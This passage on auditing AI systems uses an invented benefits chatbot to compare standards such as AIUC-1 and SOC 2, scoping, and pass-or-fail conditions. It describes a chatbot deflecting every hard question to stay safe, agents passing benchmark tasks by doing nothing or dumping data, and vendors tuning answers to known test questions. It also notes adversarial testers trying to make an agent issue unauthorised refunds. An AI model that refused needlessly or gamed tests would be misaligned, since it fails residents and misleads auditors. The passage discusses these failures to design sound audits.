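Management-system standards leave much to auditors' judgement, so two auditors may disagree about whether a process is adequate. To address this, ForHumanity, a nonprofit whose volunteers draft rules for auditing AI, tries to write each criterion so that the auditor can answer only yes or no. It publishes sets of criteria for different laws and uses, and trains people to audit against them.

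Yes-or-no criteria make audits more consistent and let an organisation see in advance what it will have to show. But many of ForHumanity's criteria concern governance and documentation, such as requirements for standing committees on ethics and algorithmic risk and for records of their decisions. An auditor can confirm that a benefits department has an ethics committee without learning whether the department's chatbot gives the right deadline for an appeal.

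A criterion can also require an organisation to measure something and compare the result with a limit that the organisation has chosen. Such a condition is precise, but the organisation decides how strict it is. Neither ForHumanity's general criteria nor IEEE CertifAIEd, an engineering association's certification programme for AI ethics, supplies a maximum rate of wrong answers that a city could apply to a benefits chatbot. The yes-or-no form is worth copying, but the new conditions would have to apply it to the chatbot's answers.

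### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 goes further towards testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as produce text. The invented chatbot takes few actions apart from passing conversations to caseworkers. Its vendor might still be able to seek a certificate, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and lets vendors decide which of their products count, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

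In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission reproduces the requirements in the release of 15 July 2026. The list has 53 entries, but AIUC has merged two of them into others, leaving 51 requirements in six domains. The table counts these requirements and the ones that call for outside testing every three months, and it classifies one short requirement from each domain.

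| Domain | Requirements | Quarterly outside tests | Sample requirement | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | "Establish safeguards to prevent personal data leakage through AI outputs and logs" | Control exists |
| Security | 10 | 1 | "Implement real-time input filtering using automated moderation tools" | Control exists |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | "evaluate system robustness to out-of-scope outputs at least every 3 months" | Test of behaviour |
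| Reliability | 4 | 2 | "Implement safeguards or technical controls to prevent hallucinated outputs" | Control exists |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | "Document AI data processing locations" | Document check |
| Society | 2 | 0 | "Implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled catastrophic system misuse" | Document check or control exists |

AIUC-1's six quarterly outside tests cover attempts to trick the system, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-specific risks, hallucinations (statements the system has made up), and tool calls (its use of other software, for example to look up a record). A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate has therefore had to let someone else examine what its system does. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable schedule of outside tests.

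Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, help the company close them, and then run the technical tests. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. AIUC has conflicts of interest because it helps companies meet the standard, tests them and certifies them.

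AIUC and the auditor therefore contribute different evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page from the British certifier, describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which the scheme combines with adversarial testing. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, lists BDO and Grant Thornton among the other auditors. A city official who recognises one of these names on a certificate should not assume that the firm tested the chatbot.

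Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The standard's text supports him on the society domain, where the main evidence on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and similar dangers is the model developer's own test results. These may be the best results available, since few deployers could run such tests, but they describe the model, not the deployment.

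Some requirements that matter to benefit recipients are optional, according to AIUC's submission: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, and giving users ways to provide feedback or stop the system. A caseworker might consider these among the most valuable safeguards a benefits chatbot could have, but the city would have to request them specifically.

### What the hallucination requirement leaves open

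Requirement D002 relates most closely to the main danger in the invented case. It reads in full: "Appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months." The accompanying guidance covers the assessors' qualifications and independence, the tests' scope and methods, and records of the results and any repairs.

myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a catalogue entry for the same requirement, lists the evidence that an auditor would normally expect. It is a report from the outside tester that contains the types of risk tested, the method, the findings, and a timetable for improvements. The entry classifies the requirement as mandatory for systems that generate text or speech.

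Neither text sets a maximum error rate. Two vendors' benefits chatbots could go through the same test, with one making up answers to 2 questions in 100 and the other to 20. If both vendors hire a qualified tester, file the report, and set dates for improvements, both meet D002 as worded, even though the second chatbot is ten times as likely to give a resident an invented answer.

AIUC may apply its own limit when it runs the tests. If so, the requirement doesn't state it, and a buyer would have to ask AIUC or the vendor. A city should also ask for the test questions, because an error rate means little without them.

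D002 would still have improved on what happened in New York. An outside tester would have examined the MyCity chatbot every three months, and the Comptroller's staff would have had a series of reports. But the staff could not have used D002 to judge whether the error rates in those reports were acceptable.

AIUC-1 does include numbers elsewhere, such as a six-month interval for reviewing legal compliance documents. Its accountability guidance also gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that should need formal approval. A 10% threshold could still miss a serious decline. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, its wrong answers would double, but its score would fall by only five percentage points, or about 5% of the original.

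A limit on hallucinations would not be enough, because a chatbot can be wrong without making anything up. If the department forgets to update a web page after the income limits change, the chatbot may repeat the old limits and cite the page. A tester who checks answers against the chatbot's sources would find no hallucination, and would have to check them against the current rules to find the error.

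A chatbot can also fail in the opposite way, by saying very little to avoid mistakes. The six outside tests check for things the system should not do. A benefits chatbot that answered every difficult question with "please contact the office" would probably do well on most of them, but it would be of little use to someone asking at midnight. None of the 51 requirements sets a minimum share of questions that the system must answer correctly and completely. An aligned deployment has to serve its users, so a standards body would need to add such a requirement.

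The standard's use of the word "customer" is another problem. Requirement E003 calls for a plan to deal with hallucinations that cause "substantial customer financial loss". If a business bot promises a discount that doesn't exist, it is fairly clear who has lost money. In the invented case, the vendor's customer is the department, but a resident loses food assistance, and the department might even spend less as a result. The conditions should therefore name residents.

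AIUC-1 leaves room for additions like these. Under requirement C001, a company must list its risks according to its industry and the setting where it uses the system, and C012 calls for quarterly outside tests of the high-risk outputs on that list. The city could require the vendor's list to include telling eligible people that they do not qualify, giving the wrong appeal deadline, and failing to offer a caseworker when a resident is about to lose their home. The outside tester would then have to look for those failures, but the city would still need to decide how many it would tolerate.

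AIUC certifies a variety of systems, which helps explain why the standard has no single limit. CFO Dive reports that it certified aIQ Capture, a KPMG agent that interviews the firm's own professionals by voice and summarises what they know. A KPMG representative said the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". A mistake in one of those summaries might waste a colleague's afternoon. A single limit for both this agent and one used by a benefits office could be needlessly expensive for KPMG or dangerously lax for a family short of food.

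### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a partner with much more influence over auditors, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2.

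A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls at a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud software firm. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to a letter among the public comments released by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA. In a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which is stronger evidence than a policy or a single inspection. Many businesses ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a software vendor with their data.

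Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for the invented chatbot. A SOC 2 examination can cover who has access to residents' personal details and how the vendor protects them. It does not include tests for hallucinations or for attempts to trick the system, which AIUC-1 adds. A small city without AI specialists might also find it easier to buy both from an accounting firm it already knows.

Even together, the two do not set a pass mark for the chatbot's answers. Processing integrity covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate and timely, but the accountant judges this against the company's own objectives. A vendor that promises its customers very little about accuracy can therefore meet its objectives easily. The city could fix this by writing a specific promise into the contract.

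Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA has also opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria. A standards body that wants accountants to examine the accuracy of AI answers, or vendors' commitments about it, could ask for that in the consultation. General criteria will probably never set a limit for benefits advice, but they could require a company to disclose the limit it uses.

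### Standards for government, media and hospitals

A standard for one sector could be more specific, since its writers know who the users are and how a mistake could harm them. So far, the schemes for public settings have mostly used that knowledge to decide which topics an organisation must consider, and have let the organisation set the limits.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for government use of AI in 2025. It is the closest match to the invented case because it is written for public agencies and covers a system from design through data, testing, deployment and monitoring to retirement. It separates required steps from recommended ones. Agencies have to define success for each system, choose suitable measures and test against them. An Australian benefits office following it would therefore have to think about its error rate before launch. But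 the standard doesn't set a pass mark for behaviour, so two offices giving the same kind of advice could accept very different error rates.

The Alliance for Audited Media, a US nonprofit that began by checking newspapers' circulation figures in 1914, offers an Ethical AI certification to media companies. The certification mainly covers a company's policies and practices, such as how people oversee AI and what the company discloses about its use. This may reassure advertisers and readers that a publisher takes AI ethics seriously, but the certification does not set a maximum number of factual errors in articles written with AI. A circulation audit, by contrast, produces a number that an advertiser can compare with the publisher's claim.

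In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. It worked with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies, and the two also planned a voluntary certification. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should check that a tool works for their own patients and keep checking after they introduce it, but the guidance sets no limit on how many cases a tool may miss.

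Hospitals have a good argument for local limits. A tool that flags possible strokes may need a different limit from one that drafts appointment letters, and a tool's accuracy can vary with each hospital's patients and equipment. It would be more reasonable to set a limit for one task, such as the share of strokes a tool may miss, than to set a single limit for all health care AI. Every hospital would then be required to measure that share the same way.

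### Who should choose the limit

None of these standards, from ISO/IEC 42001 to the hospital guidance, sets a general limit on how often an AI system may give the public wrong information. Their procedures are more developed. Auditors know how to inspect records, test controls over a period and follow up on repairs, and AIUC-1 adds a timetable for outside tests. The standards mainly lack conditions precise enough for auditors to use these procedures to pass or fail a chatbot's answers. Audit firms have a commercial reason to argue this, since they sell the procedures and would gain work from new conditions. But the texts of the standards support the argument, although methods for testing AI behaviour are less settled than methods for checking records.

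AIUC's submission shows where the gap lies through an example in which an AI agent at a financial institution might issue an unauthorised refund. The institution restricts the agent to approved payment tools, caps the size or number of transactions, and records each tool call. An outside tester then tries to make the agent break the rules. The final report lists the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk. AIUC adds that the institution, not the assessor, "decides whether the deployment falls within risk appetite", meaning the amount of risk it is willing to take.

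Letting an organization choose its own risk limit makes sense for a bank that will have to cover the cost of bad refunds, but not for a benefits office. If the office's chatbot wrongly turns a resident away, the resident goes without food assistance and the office saves money. An office that chooses the limit alone is deciding how much risk other people should take.

The strongest reason for caution is that a badly chosen limit could do harm. If it is too strict, the city may switch off a chatbot that gives better information than residents can get from a crowded phone line. If the vendor learns the test questions, it may improve those answers and neglect the rest. These risks are reasons to choose the limit carefully and keep some questions secret, but they don't justify letting the audited organisation choose the limit.

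The group writing the city's conditions could therefore take a good deal from the existing standards: ISO/IEC 42001's records of risks and decisions, ForHumanity's yes-or-no form, and AIUC-1's quarterly tests by outsiders. The group would have to add the limits on wrong and unhelpful answers itself, and give residents a say in choosing them.

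## Fixing exactly what is being audited

A limit on wrong answers has to apply to a particular system. In the invented case, the vendor could meet the limit with a demonstration copy that runs on a newer model, answers only in English and searches a tidy set of pages prepared for the test, while residents used a different system. Before any testing starts, the auditor, the vendor and the department need to agree in writing on exactly which system the audit covers.

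That agreement needs to specify both the system boundary, which lists the components and people the auditor will examine, and the operating envelope that the approval will cover. AIUC defines the envelope broadly, to include approval requirements and rules for escalating problems.

### Drawing the boundary

One practical way to draw the boundary is to follow one question from the resident to its consequences. Suppose a mother types in Spanish on her phone that she missed an interview and asks whether she will lose her food benefits. The vendor's software adds the department's instructions and the earlier conversation, searches the rulebooks for relevant passages, and sends everything to the model. The model drafts a reply, which a filter may block. The mother then acts on the answer or asks for a caseworker. The boundary should include anything on this route that could change the answer or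 what she can do about it.

| What to name | What could go wrong if the scope omits it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The developer replaces the model, and the answers change overnight |
| Instructions | An instruction to keep replies short makes the chatbot drop the exceptions to a rule |
| Retrieval sources (the documents it searches) | The test copy has this year's income limits, and the live one has last year's |
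| Tools | The vendor adds an eligibility calculator that nobody has tested |
| Permissions | The chatbot can open case files, and the auditor doesn't know |
| Memory | One resident's details appear in the next person's conversation on a library computer |
| Human handoff points | The chatbot offers a caseworker when none is on duty |
| User groups | The testers write like caseworkers, and the residents don't |
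| Languages | Good results in English hide bad ones in Spanish |

AIUC recommends a similar list for financial firms that use AI agents, and adds monitoring and recovery from failures. Its list does not mention languages, which a public service can't leave out.

User groups are also easy to forget. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, although safety depends on who uses a system and for what purpose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that in a medical test called IatroBench, all five models it could test gave less information when a clinical case was framed as a patient's query instead of a doctor's consultation. Caseworkers who tested a benefits chatbot in their own professional language might likewise get fuller answers than residents do.

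A boundary can also grow too large to audit if it includes everything that affects the chatbot's answers, such as the developer's training data and the state office that sets the income limits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a rule from aviation that auditors test evidence at the same level as the requirement. If a condition gives residents facing eviction the right to reach a caseworker within ten minutes, the caseworkers are inside the boundary. If no condition concerns how the developer trained the model, the auditor can record the model's version and leave its training out. The scope should list such exclusions so that readers don't assume someone checked them.

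### What a test of the model leaves out

Developers often publish safety results for a model on its own, and a vendor might offer these as evidence that its chatbot is safe. Gringras tested how well such results hold up when the model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organises its work. Six leading models answered questions about bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They answered both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, and Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers.

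On average, two of the scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. One made the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several AI agents. The third, called map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers. It split a question into parts, sent them to the model separately and combined the replies.

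Individual models varied much more. On the same sycophancy questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A buyer who saw only the models' direct scores would not have known that the same software would make one worse and the other better.

This is probably partly because map-reduce changed the questions. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model answered a different question from the one on the test. Gringras found that format alone could change scores on otherwise identical questions by about 5 to 20 points, and attributes this to measurement, since each format needs its own scoring method. The experiment therefore shows that software can change what a model is asked without the evaluator knowing, but it doesn't prove that scaffolds make models less safe.

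The invented chatbot could have the same problem. If the vendor's software shortened long messages before passing them to the model, it might cut the sentence where a resident mentions a disabled child. The model could then answer the shortened message correctly without taking the child's disability into account.

The department can use published model results to rule out weak models cheaply, but it still has to test the chatbot itself. The case for relying on model tests is that testing every configuration is expensive, and that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But none of the scaffolds included an outdated rulebook or a caseworker who didn't answer, and either could easily cause a benefits chatbot to fail. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build the experiment,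 and says an independent team should repeat it.

### Research on auditing whole systems

Davis and colleagues reviewed the research on AI audits that cover more than the model. They begin with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The analyses they cite attribute the crashes to a change in the control software that did not get adequate review, and to pilots' lack of training in handling the resulting errors. Aviation already had dedicated audits of how an aircraft's parts work together, and Davis and colleagues wanted to know whether AI had anything comparable.

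They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened the titles and abstracts. Two of the three reviewers voted on each document, and all three discussed any disagreements. They kept the 58 documents that concerned an audit of an AI system and examined connections beyond the model.

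Of these, 38 proposed or outlined an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one. Only 26 used the word "auditor", and more than half did not explicitly assign anyone the role of auditor. The documents that mentioned an auditor usually omitted that person's position and qualifications. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than one in twenty referred to an established standard or certification.

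Some of the documents assessed only the model, although the reviewers had chosen them for looking beyond it. One study described its subject as AI systems for classifying melanoma, but reported only measures of the model, such as the share of cancers it detected.

The review probably misses much professional practice, because it left out ISO and IEEE standards, academic databases contain little commercial work, and the search predates AIUC-1. Still, the literature it covers offers no proven method for a standards body to borrow.

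A standards body could still sort the connections that need checking as Davis and colleagues do, into those between the components of one system, those between a system and its surroundings, and those between two AI systems. For the invented chatbot, an auditor would check that the search delivers the current rulebook page to the model, that a caseworker receives the conversation when a resident asks for help, and that the vendor's software still works after the developer updates the model.

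### How a scope goes wrong

A vendor with several products has a reason to certify the one most likely to pass. If the vendor in the invented case also sold an appointment scheduler, it could have the scheduler audited and display the certificate on its home page. AIUC-1 would allow this, and also lets the vendor choose the tools, data flows and setting that the audit covers, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Schellman replies in effect that organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is the right order, but Schellman describes it as typical, not as required. A city can settle which product is audited by naming it in the contract. Laws can leave similar gaps, as New York City's hiring law does by narrowly defining the tools it covers.

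An audit with a narrow scope can be honest, but it causes problems if buyers can't tell how narrow the scope was. The researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, one of the cases in the review, examined only one product because they could not get access to the company's other tools, and they made that limit clear.

Zeltser, who wrote the critique of AIUC-1, warns that a certificate for "the agent", with no further detail, usually won't cover what the buyer uses. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board distinguishes an agent from an "agentic system", which is everything the agent works through and may include its instructions, data, permissions and human oversight. A certificate for the chatbot's "agent" could therefore leave out both the rulebook and the caseworkers.

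Caseworkers are easy to leave out of an audit because they don't look like part of an AI system. An auditor who checked only whether the chatbot offered a caseworker could record a pass every time, even if residents who accepted the offer waited 40 minutes and gave up. Only four of the 58 documents in the review assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to make and correct decisions. Caseworkers might reasonably fear that an audit would check their individual performance. To address this, the scope can cover waiting times, training and the power to correct the chatbot, but exclude individual staff records.

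### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

Suppose the income limits for food benefits change on 1 October. The department updates its web page that morning, but the vendor's software copies the page only once a month, so the chatbot gives residents outdated limits until November. Yet the department can truthfully say that it published the right figures, the vendor that it copied the page on schedule, and the model's developer that the model accurately repeated what it received.

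Existing guidance often assigns duties by role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes an organisation that uses AI services responsible for its own internal controls, and the Alliance publishes separate guidelines for the companies that build applications. This is a sensible start, but an auditor who checked the department against one document and the vendor against the other might find nothing wrong with the monthly copy. AIUC-1 includes an optional recommendation to document which security duties belong to the platform and which to the deployer.

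The law doesn't always settle the question either. Davis and colleagues note that the EU AI Act leaves unclear how much a company can modify another firm's model before it takes on legal duties of its own. They also describe Belo, an Argentine fintech startup that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. A company that builds on someone else's model may be held responsible for a failure it could do little to prevent.

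The best solution is to give each task one owner, including tasks that connect two organisations. In the invented case, the developer would supply a fixed version of the model and give notice before withdrawing it. The vendor would be responsible for the instructions, the search, the tools and the nightly copy of the rulebooks. The department would write the rules, staff the handoff and decide whether the service stays on. It should also answer to residents for the whole service, since they have no contract with the vendor and may not know the vendor exists. If the vendor caused an error, the department can put things right for residents and then pursue the vendor under the contract.

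### A specimen scope for the invented chatbot

The scope statement below is invented, like the chatbot it describes. A real one would add exact file names and version numbers.

| Item | What the approval covers | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explaining eligibility rules, documents, deadlines and appeals for the city's housing and food benefits | Department |
| Prohibited uses | Deciding applications, looking up cases, giving immigration advice | Vendor |
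| Model | The developer's model, fixed version of 3 August 2026 | Vendor |
| Instructions | Version 12, with its filters | Vendor |
| Text of the sources | The department's benefit pages and two rulebooks | Department |
| Copy of the sources | Refreshed every night | Vendor |
| Tools and permissions | Searching the sources and transferring a conversation, with no access to case files | Vendor |
| Memory | The current conversation only | Vendor |
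| Human handoff | Weekdays from 9 to 5, when a resident asks or mentions eviction or having no food; emergency numbers at other times | Department |
| Users | Adult residents and people helping them, including those who use screen readers | Department |
| Languages | English and Spanish; in other languages, only the number of an interpreter line | Department |
| Outside the audit | The model's training, individual staff records, final decisions on benefits | Department |

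The department could make this audit easier to pass by narrowing what the system is allowed to handle. If it removed Spanish, for example, the vendor would have one fewer set of answers to get right, but many residents would lose the service. The legal aid lawyers, caseworkers and benefit recipients who write the conditions should therefore approve the exclusions too.

They should also compare the scope with how residents use the chatbot. If one conversation in ten turned out to be in Haitian Creole, the interpreter line might not be enough, and the department would have to hire more interpreters or add the language to the chatbot. Adding it would take the chatbot outside its approved envelope, so the auditor would have to test the answers in Haitian Creole before residents relied on them.

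## Turning a value into a condition that can pass or fail

The scope statement identifies the system to test but doesn't define a good answer. The people writing conditions for the hypothetical benefits chatbot probably agree that it should be truthful, fair and respectful, but they may not discover how much they disagree until they have to decide which replies should fail.

### From a value to a verdict

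A group can turn a value into a condition in eight steps. The table takes one value through all of them, with invented numbers.

| Step | What the group decides | Answer for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What matters | People should get the food benefits they are entitled to |
| Harm or duty | What the value requires of a system in this role | The chatbot must not turn eligible people away |
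| Observable event | What two auditors could both see happen | A reply tells an eligible resident that a rule excludes them |
| Measure | What to count, and what to divide it by | Such replies as a share of all questions about eligible residents |
| Test situation | Which system, users and circumstances | The live version, with questions in residents' own words |
| Threshold | Which result is good enough | No more than 2 in 100 |
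| Accepted evidence | What the auditor will rely on | Full transcripts of a test that the vendor did not write |
| Exceptions | What does not count | Rules that changed in the past 24 hours, because the vendor copies the rulebooks nightly |

The duty depends on the role. Software that decided applications would also have to give reasons for a refusal, but this chatbot only explains the rules.

Choosing the observable event is hard because people can interpret the same reply differently. Suppose the chatbot replies, "You may not qualify, so check before you apply." An engineer might call this cautious. Someone who has dealt with benefits offices for years might read it as a no and stop there. Before anyone starts counting, the group has to decide whether to treat such a reply as turning someone away.

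Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend having this argument separately from the argument about test methods. They borrow a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy. A researcher starts with a broad concept, narrows it to an explicit definition tied to things people can observe, builds instruments such as scoring rules, and uses them to take measurements. Benefit recipients can argue about the definition without knowing how to build a test. If nobody writes the definition down, the engineers who design the scoring rules decide what the concept means, and few other people can see what they decided.

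The framework ends with a measurement, but an auditor has to reach a verdict, so a condition must also specify a threshold, what evidence is accepted and any exceptions. Settling these before the test prevents the kind of dispute that OTI and the New York City Comptroller's auditors had over which speed limit applied to the MyCity chatbot.

### Construct validity

A condition can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence, however carefully the teacher marks it.

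τ-bench, a well-known benchmark for AI agents, shows how this can go wrong. An agent handles simulated customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop, and it passes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this method because it removes subjective judgement from the scoring. But in some tasks the right response is to change nothing. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. The scoring was objective, but over a third of the airline score was available to an agent with no ability to serve customers.

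One fix is to require something that a silent agent can't provide. An agent would pass the refund task only if it left the database unchanged and told the customer why. Even this could be too easy, because a second agent, which simply output all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The scorer should therefore also fail replies that bury the answer in irrelevant material. Running a do-nothing agent first would show how much of a score requires no work. Some of the problem remains, since *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent that did nothing still passed 5 of 115 shop tasks.

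A test can also fail an agent that behaved sensibly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check in which AI models read transcripts of failed airline tasks alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. An auditor should read a sample of passes too, because the do-nothing agent's results would never appear among the failures.

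The measure in the table above has the same fault as τ-bench. A chatbot that never answered, or that told everybody they qualified, would never turn an eligible resident away. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) suggests a fix. Its test has two questions about each of 50 US government benefits, one about an eligible person and one about an ineligible person. A chatbot that always said yes would get half the questions right, but it would score zero if the auditor gave credit only when both answers in a pair were correct.

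These faults are probably common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A standards body that adopts a benchmark because it is popular may therefore rely on a score whose link to the value is untested.

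The same concern applies when an AI model grades the replies, which saves money on large tests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines such graders using measurement theory. Caseworkers could grade a sample of the benefits chatbot's replies without seeing the model's grades. If the model often passed replies that the caseworkers failed, the auditor should not use the model's grades.

### Correct answers about eligibility

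The five conditions that follow are invented, and so are their thresholds. They apply to the version of the chatbot in the scope statement.

A vague version of the first would be "The chatbot gives accurate information about benefits." A testable version uses the paired questions:

> For each of 100 benefit rules, the auditor describes two residents who differ in one fact, so that the rule excludes only one of them. The chatbot must explain both cases correctly for at least 95 rules. It may wrongly turn away no more than 2 of the 100 eligible residents. Rules that changed in the past 24 hours do not count.

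The second limit is stricter because turning away an eligible person can leave a family without food. Caseworkers could answer the same questions to show how the chatbot compares with the existing service. Their error rate should not automatically become the limit, though, because a chatbot that gets a rule wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks about it, not just the people who speak to one caseworker.

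The auditor also needs reliable reference answers. Lawyers or experienced caseworkers could write them from the rulebooks, and appeal records could supply difficult cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) draws on California's public registry of appeal decisions on food benefits, which records the agency's reasons, the applicant's challenge and the outcome. Appeal records are useful for finding errors, but people who appeal are not typical applicants, so these records should supply only some of the questions.

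This test leaves out much of the mess of real conversations. Its descriptions contain the fact that matters, which a worried parent may not mention. The test also does not check whether residents understand a correct answer.

### Admitting uncertainty

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a chatbot on food benefits in Indiana. When an answer could have significant implications, such as an answer about eligibility, the chatbot must add that the information "may not be entirely accurate". It must also advise users to consult agency staff when an answer could significantly affect them or carries a high risk of error.

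These instructions are reasonable as a precaution, but they make a poor condition. Most questions to a benefits chatbot have significant implications, so the warning would appear on good and bad answers alike. A resident could not tell from it which answers to doubt. "The chatbot is honest about its limits" would be just as hard to audit. A better condition makes the chatbot distinguish between what it can and cannot answer:

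> The auditor asks the chatbot 50 questions that the approved sources answer and 50 that they do not, because a rule is missing, two pages conflict, or the resident has left out a necessary fact. The chatbot may decline to answer no more than 3 of the first group. For at least 45 of the second group, it must state what it cannot determine and name the missing fact or an office that can help. A general disclaimer does not count as an admission of uncertainty.

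The limit on declining prevents the vendor from passing with a chatbot that declines every question. But the auditor can test only gaps that somebody has noticed. If a rulebook page contains an error that nobody has spotted, the chatbot will probably repeat it confidently, and this condition won't reveal the error. The condition also treats uncertainty as all or nothing, although a caseworker might say that an application is unlikely to succeed but worth trying.

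### Reaching a human

"Human support is available" could describe a phone number that nobody answers. For the invented chatbot, the condition has to cover both the offer and the wait:

> On weekdays from 9 to 5, when a resident asks for a person or mentions eviction or having no food, the chatbot must offer a caseworker in its next reply. At least 90% of residents who accept must reach one within ten minutes. Residents who give up while waiting count as failures, unless they leave within the first minute. At other times, the chatbot must give the emergency numbers and the office's opening hours.

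It is essential to count the people who give up, because if the department measured only the average wait of residents who got through, its figures could improve as more of the others gave up. The auditor should accept the department's transfer records only after checking them against its own test conversations.

Access to a person matters because an application can fail for reasons other than eligibility. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that US agencies deny food benefits to many eligible people over missed interviews or application errors. A caseworker could rebook the interview, but this chatbot cannot. Meeting the ten-minute limit would be expensive, though, because staff need to understand complex policies and look up live cases. Call-centre staff who work on eligibility must also be public employees hired under merit rules, so a department can't pass the test by hiring a cheap outside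 call centre.

The condition does not cover what happens after the caseworker answers. A department could meet it with staff who answer quickly but tell every caller to try again the next day. A further condition could require that caseworkers have the authority to correct a wrong answer, but judging how well they listen would be much harder.

### Equal quality across languages

A promise to "serve all residents equally" does not specify what should be equal. The length of replies could match perfectly while the Spanish ones contained more errors. The group could require equal correctness instead:

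Spanish speakers who have applied for benefits write Spanish versions of the eligibility questions. The chatbot must meet the eligibility condition separately in English and Spanish. The number of rules it explains correctly may differ by no more than 3 in 100 between the two languages.

Without the separate requirement for each language, the vendor could close a gap by making the English answers worse. A ratio between groups, such as the impact ratio in New York City's hiring law, has the same weakness when used alone. People who have applied for benefits should write the questions, because professional translators tend to produce tidier Spanish than residents type on their phones.

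An average for Spanish can still hide poor service to some speakers. People whose first language is Mixtec or K'iche' may write Spanish very differently from someone who went to school in Madrid. The condition also excludes residents who use neither language, since the chatbot gives them only the number of an interpreter line. The auditor could check that the number is right and that someone answers, but this would not make the service equal.

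### No action without consent

The invented chatbot can take one action with serious consequences, which is to send a resident's conversation to a caseworker. The conversation might mention an illness or a relative's immigration status. "The chatbot respects residents' choices" is therefore worth making precise:

> Before transferring a conversation, the chatbot must tell the resident what the caseworker will see and wait for a yes. The chatbot fails if the auditor finds any transfer without a recorded yes, whether in the test conversations or in a month of transfer records. A request for a caseworker does not by itself count as consent to share earlier messages.

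A limit of zero makes sense here because ordinary software can block the transfer until the resident agrees, though it would be unrealistic for wrong answers. τ-bench is a useful model for the evidence because its scorer compares records instead of relying on the agent's account. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing one database entry in a successful run reduced its score from 1 to 0. But comparing final records would miss an agent that took the right action without asking. The auditor also needs to know the order of events, which timestamps can show without exposing the text of real conversations.

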